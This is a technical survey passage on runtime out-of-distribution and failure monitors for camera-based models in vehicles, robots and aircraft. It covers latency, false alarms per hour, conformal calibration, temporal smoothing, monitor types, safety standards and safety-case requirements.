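With 1,000 class means, a naive implementation of the Mahalanobis distance multiplies by the precision matrix 1,000 times, which takes more computation than the backbone. The designer can avoid this by factoring $\Sigma^{-1}=A^\top A$ and storing $A\mu_k$ for each class mean $\mu_k$. The detector then computes $Az$ once and measures Euclidean distances to the stored vectors, which takes 6.2 million multiplications in total. Kernel PCA also takes little computation, whereas PRISM-V's stored matrices can take up far more memory than its small network.

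These detectors add little computation only if the backbone is already running. A monitor that uses the penultimate features of the classifier it protects doesn't have to compute them again, but one that needs a second network, such as Yang and colleagues' DINOv2 filter, requires another pass over the image.

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) timed two versions of a monitoring method for a robot-control model on a desktop graphics card. The version that reused activations from the control model took 0.17 milliseconds, while the version that used image features from a separate DINO network took 7.3 milliseconds. The extra network brought no clear benefit. The DINO version had an AUROC of 88.1% for recognising failed runs, compared with 90.4% for the version that reused activations, but it scored higher on tasks absent from the monitor's training data (66.7% compared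 with 63.4%). In *Foresight* (2026), another robot monitor, extracting features with an added backbone of 1.3 billion parameters took 182.73 milliseconds on an H200 graphics card, and the small network that computed the score took 0.08 milliseconds.

### Latency on embedded hardware

Multiplication counts give only a rough estimate of running time. *RAMS* (2026) reports latencies on the same embedded computer, a Jetson Orin, ranging from 3.41 milliseconds using the graphics processor through TensorRT to 127.52 milliseconds on the main processor alone. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) found that parameter count and desktop speed predicted embedded latency imperfectly. It recommends reporting the 95th percentile as well as the mean, because a real-time schedule depends on the slow cases. If that percentile is 40 milliseconds, at least 5% of frames miss the 33-millisecond deadline of a 30-frame-per-second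 camera, even if the mean is 20.

Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, measured detectors on a small robot with a Jetson Nano and 2 GB of memory, too little for the nearest-neighbour vectors in the table. Their detectors discard the decoder of a variational autoencoder after training and score the encoder's latent output. They tested three ways to shrink the encoder:

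- **Quantization** stores the weights with fewer bits.
- **Pruning** sets the least important weights to zero.
- **Distillation** trains a smaller "student" network to replace the original.

The original detector for unusual brightness took up 67.4 MB and had an AUROC of 85.2%. Storing its weights as 8-bit integers reduced its size to about 18 MB. This smaller detector took 90 milliseconds per image when the software computed the scaling factors for each image, and 56 milliseconds, or only about 18 frames a second, when it fixed them in advance. Removing one fully connected layer cut the original to 26.7 MB. Removing a convolutional layer instead cut it to 1.6 MB but gave a lower AUROC.

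Bansal and colleagues then combined the methods for a second detector, which looks for unusual motion between frames. They pruned half the weights, removed the layer with the most zeros, and trained the shortened network as the student. They repeated this until the AUROC fell too far, then searched for the largest share of weights they could still prune. Execution time fell by 20% on the graphics processor and 28% on the main processor, while the AUROC stayed within 5% of the original. The training loss rose much more than the AUROC fell, because the loss rose by similar amounts for ID and OOD images. Measuring the AUROC requires OOD examples, so a designer without them cannot tell when to stop the search.

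Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, removed half of the neurons from each layer of a similar encoder. This reduced its size from 12.4 to 4.37 MB and its running time on the Jetson Nano's main processor from 131.83 to 54.33 milliseconds. They chose the main processor because another model may occupy the graphics processor. The AUROC fell from 97% to about 86% for rain and from 88% to about 80% for unfamiliar backgrounds, although they describe detection performance as preserved. For rain, the share of misranked pairs therefore rose from 3% to about 14%.

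These encoders have an advantage over a plain feature residual because separate parts of the latent vector respond to rain and background, which can help the system choose a suitable action. However, they require a second network, even after compression.

### False alarms per hour

At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour. The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ordinary frames, would wrongly flag 5,400 of them. To flag only one an hour, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 108,000, or about 0.0009%.

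AUROC does little to reveal this problem. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested surveillance detectors at a threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames. At 10 frames a second, the median was about 31,931 false alarms an hour, out of a possible 36,000. When the training and test images came from the same dataset, the median was still 26,406.

Demonstrating a very low rate takes a lot of data. If the true false-alarm rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent ID frames is $(1-p)^n$. A test without any false alarms supports a rate below $p$ at 95% confidence if

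$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or approximately}\qquad n\ge\frac{3}{p}.$$

For $p=1/108{,}000$, this requires about 324,000 independent frames. One false alarm during the test would raise the requirement to about 512,000.

The same calculation works with hours instead of frames if alarms occur independently at a constant rate. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes a monitor for covered or altered cameras that raised no false alarm in 9.09 camera-hours. This supports an upper bound of 0.33 false alarms an hour, or almost eight a day.

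The result applies only to the conditions in the test. A simpler method in the same study, which compares image histograms, raised no false alarms in 8.61 hours of ordinary surveillance video. On 0.48 hours of video with camera shake, bad weather and similar disturbances, it raised false alarms at a rate of 46 an hour.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns a set of ID scores into a threshold with a known false-alarm probability. The designer sorts $n$ scores from images outside the reference set and uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where

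$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm probability. If the new ID score is equally likely to take any place in the order of all $n+1$ scores, it exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. The scores don't need to follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape.

With 999 calibration scores and a target false-alarm rate of $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For $\alpha=1/108{,}000$, the designer needs at least 107,999 scores, and with exactly that many, the threshold is the largest. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 107,999 independent frames, about 37% of these sets would give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds the target. With 324,000 frames and the largest score still used as the threshold, this falls to 5%.

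Calibration also fails if conditions change between calibration and use. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot-control models, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 7.25% on new runs of one model and 7.04% on another.

### Consecutive frames

Two frames taken 33 milliseconds apart show almost the same scene, so their scores are not independent. If reflected sunlight causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. Three hours of video contain 324,000 frames, but if the scene changes only every ten seconds, they contain 1,080 different scenes.

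This dependence limits what a designer can gain by waiting for several flagged frames in a row. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ordinary frames and the system raises an alarm after four consecutive flags. With independent frames, this would happen about 0.6 times an hour. Now suppose that, after a flagged frame, the next is flagged with probability 0.9. The 5,400 flagged frames then form 540 runs with an average length of ten, and the number of alarms per hour is

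$$540\times0.9^3\approx394.$$

To bring this below one an hour, the system would have to wait for 61 consecutive flags, which would delay the alarm until two seconds after the first flag.

A cumulative sum uses the size of each score as well as the number of flags. For a score $s_t$ in frame $t$, it computes

$$C_t=\max(0,\,C_{t-1}+s_t-b),$$

where $b$ is slightly above the normal average score. With $b=1$ and an alarm threshold of 5, a single score of 3 raises the sum only to 2, and normal scores of 0.5 return it to zero after four frames. A constant score of 2 reaches the threshold after five frames. Bansal and colleagues' brightness detector combines a cumulative sum with conformal confidence values, because lighting rarely changes completely from one frame to the next.

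Published results support smoothing over time, but the benefit varies. *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) found that accumulating evidence over time gave fewer false alarms than using single frames, and derived a bound on the false-alarm rate. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) credits much of its reduction in false alarms to a rule that an event must persist over several frames. In *TRIM* (2026), which monitors three-dimensional object detection, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% recall only from 82.6% to 77.4%.

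Designers can calibrate on whole journeys to avoid treating neighbouring frames as independent. They record the highest smoothed score in each journey and apply the conformal rule to these maxima. Nineteen journeys are enough to limit false alarms to 5% of future journeys, provided that all the journeys are comparable. Nineteen trips along the same road on a sunny afternoon would provide little evidence about the false alarm rate in winter.

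### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Even a perfectly calibrated OOD detector may raise the wrong alarms, because a model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of monitor. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is within its intended operating conditions. An OOD monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the model's answer is wrong.

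Dario and colleagues classify any monitor that uses the model's internal features as an OMS monitor, because an unusual feature vector may come from the image or from the model's misinterpretation of it. By this definition, most detectors based on compact features are OMS monitors, so tests should measure whether they catch the model's errors.

Their experiment used YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, to find runways in synthetic images of aircraft approaches. They trained it on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The ODD monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it was within a permitted approach cone. The OOD monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The OMS monitor grouped the logits of correct detections into clusters, drew a box around each cluster,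 and flagged new logits outside the boxes.

Without a monitor, YOLOv5-n made an error on 20.2% of the test images. Using all three monitors reduced the share of images with an undetected error to 10.5%, but the monitors also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of all images. The next table gives context for these figures. All its entries are percentages calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
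|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 20.5 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 19.1 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 10.6 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| All three | 40.8 | 48.0 | 17.7 |

Rejecting 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the errors. The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than random rejection, while the OMS monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. All three together caught almost half of the errors, but mainly by rejecting many images. Predictions on the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than predictions without monitoring. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

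The order of the monitors changed on corrupted images. Under the strongest noise, YOLOv5-n was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. The OMS monitor uses the logits of detected runways, so it may have had no logits to check when YOLOv5-n missed the runway completely. The OOD monitor was too strict in moderate fog, where it rejected 78.6% of the images, although YOLOv5-n was right on three quarters of those.

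### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

The most dangerous error for a car's object detector may be missing a pedestrian. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor called KGFP specifically to detect this error. They labelled an image unsafe if the object detector YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it.

KGFP takes features from YOLOv8 at three scales and a global image vector from a frozen DINO network. A small trained network combines them and produces two 64-dimensional vectors. Training makes these vectors point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. The monitor accepts an image if the cosine similarity between the two vectors is high enough.

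With a threshold chosen to reject 5% of safe images, KGFP raised the share of people in accepted images that YOLOv8 found from 64.3% to 84.5%. On the same images, detectors based on the feature residual, nearest neighbours and channel products reached 65.1% to 65.5%. Their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 52.5% to 54.3%, compared with 92.9% for KGFP. Evidently, YOLOv8 often missed people in images whose features looked normal.

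The OOD detectors were trained only on safe images, while KGFP was also trained on examples of failures. A version of KGFP that replaced cosine similarity with an ordinary classification layer reached 83.7%, so cosine similarity accounts for little of the gain. A network trained with the same labels on DINO features alone reached 69.1%, which suggests that combining the two sets of features matters more.

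The advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image. Averaged over cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, the share of people found in accepted images was 34.2% with KGFP and 29.1% without a monitor. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new domains as well, which contradicts its results. For sketches, the feature residual did better than KGFP (34.1% against 29.5%).

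KGFP also needs a DINO pass for each image, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave its latency to future work. They suggest checking only every few frames of a video, which would save computation but delay some alarms. A system that is expected to make ordinary errors and encounter unfamiliar conditions may need a failure predictor as well as an OOD detector.

### Standards and guidance

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning components. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction, for example when a camera model misreads an unfamiliar sign. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) places OMS monitoring within the scope of ISO 21448. For the response to a detected OMS input, it follows ISO 26262, under which a system with a hardware fault should move to a safe state and let the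 operator keep control. The paper found no standard that prescribes a particular method for detecting OMS inputs.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, covers both faults and insufficient performance of AI components. In aviation, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which an AI component should work, including environment, location and time of day. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA recommends that training data represent these conditions and stresses the need for OOD monitoring. A designer must still show that the chosen monitor suits the system's hazards.

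### What a safety argument needs beyond AUROC

Developers usually present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues describe how developers derive requirements for each component from the hazards of the whole system. They criticise papers that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%.

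The argument must cover what happens after an alarm. A car might slow down, an aircraft might abandon its landing, and a hospital might pass the image to a radiologist. Each action has a downside and may create a new hazard, such as a car braking suddenly in fast traffic. *RESCUE* calculated when acting on an alarm was worthwhile for two robot-control models. The monitor caught 87.9% of the first model's failures, but acting on its alarms was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate was below 1.01%, and the actual rate was 7.25%. For the second model, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

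The alarm must also leave enough time to act. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If an obstacle becomes visible at 100 metres, the system has 1.6 seconds to detect the problem and start braking. The rule that requires 61 flagged frames would take two seconds, so its alarm would come too late despite its low false-alarm rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore judge a monitor by both its false-alarm rate and its average detection time. Slow changes need a different check. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an agricultural robot whose surroundings change as plants grow. A monitor may detect this change only by comparing data over a long period.

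Failures that affect both the model and its monitor are harder to quantify. Suppose the model is wrong on 1 in 1,000 images and the monitor misses 10% of a set of test anomalies. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one undetected error per 10,000 images. If the monitor relies on the same features as the model and misses 80% of the images that cause errors, the true rate is 1 in 1,250. The safety case therefore needs the monitor's miss rate on the model's errors, measured separately for each important hazard.

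A monitor that uses different information from the model is less likely to fail when the model does. In the landing study, simple image statistics detected the noise that the feature-based monitor missed, and the position check did not use the image at all. Even these monitors can fail together with the model if they share its camera, computer or power supply.
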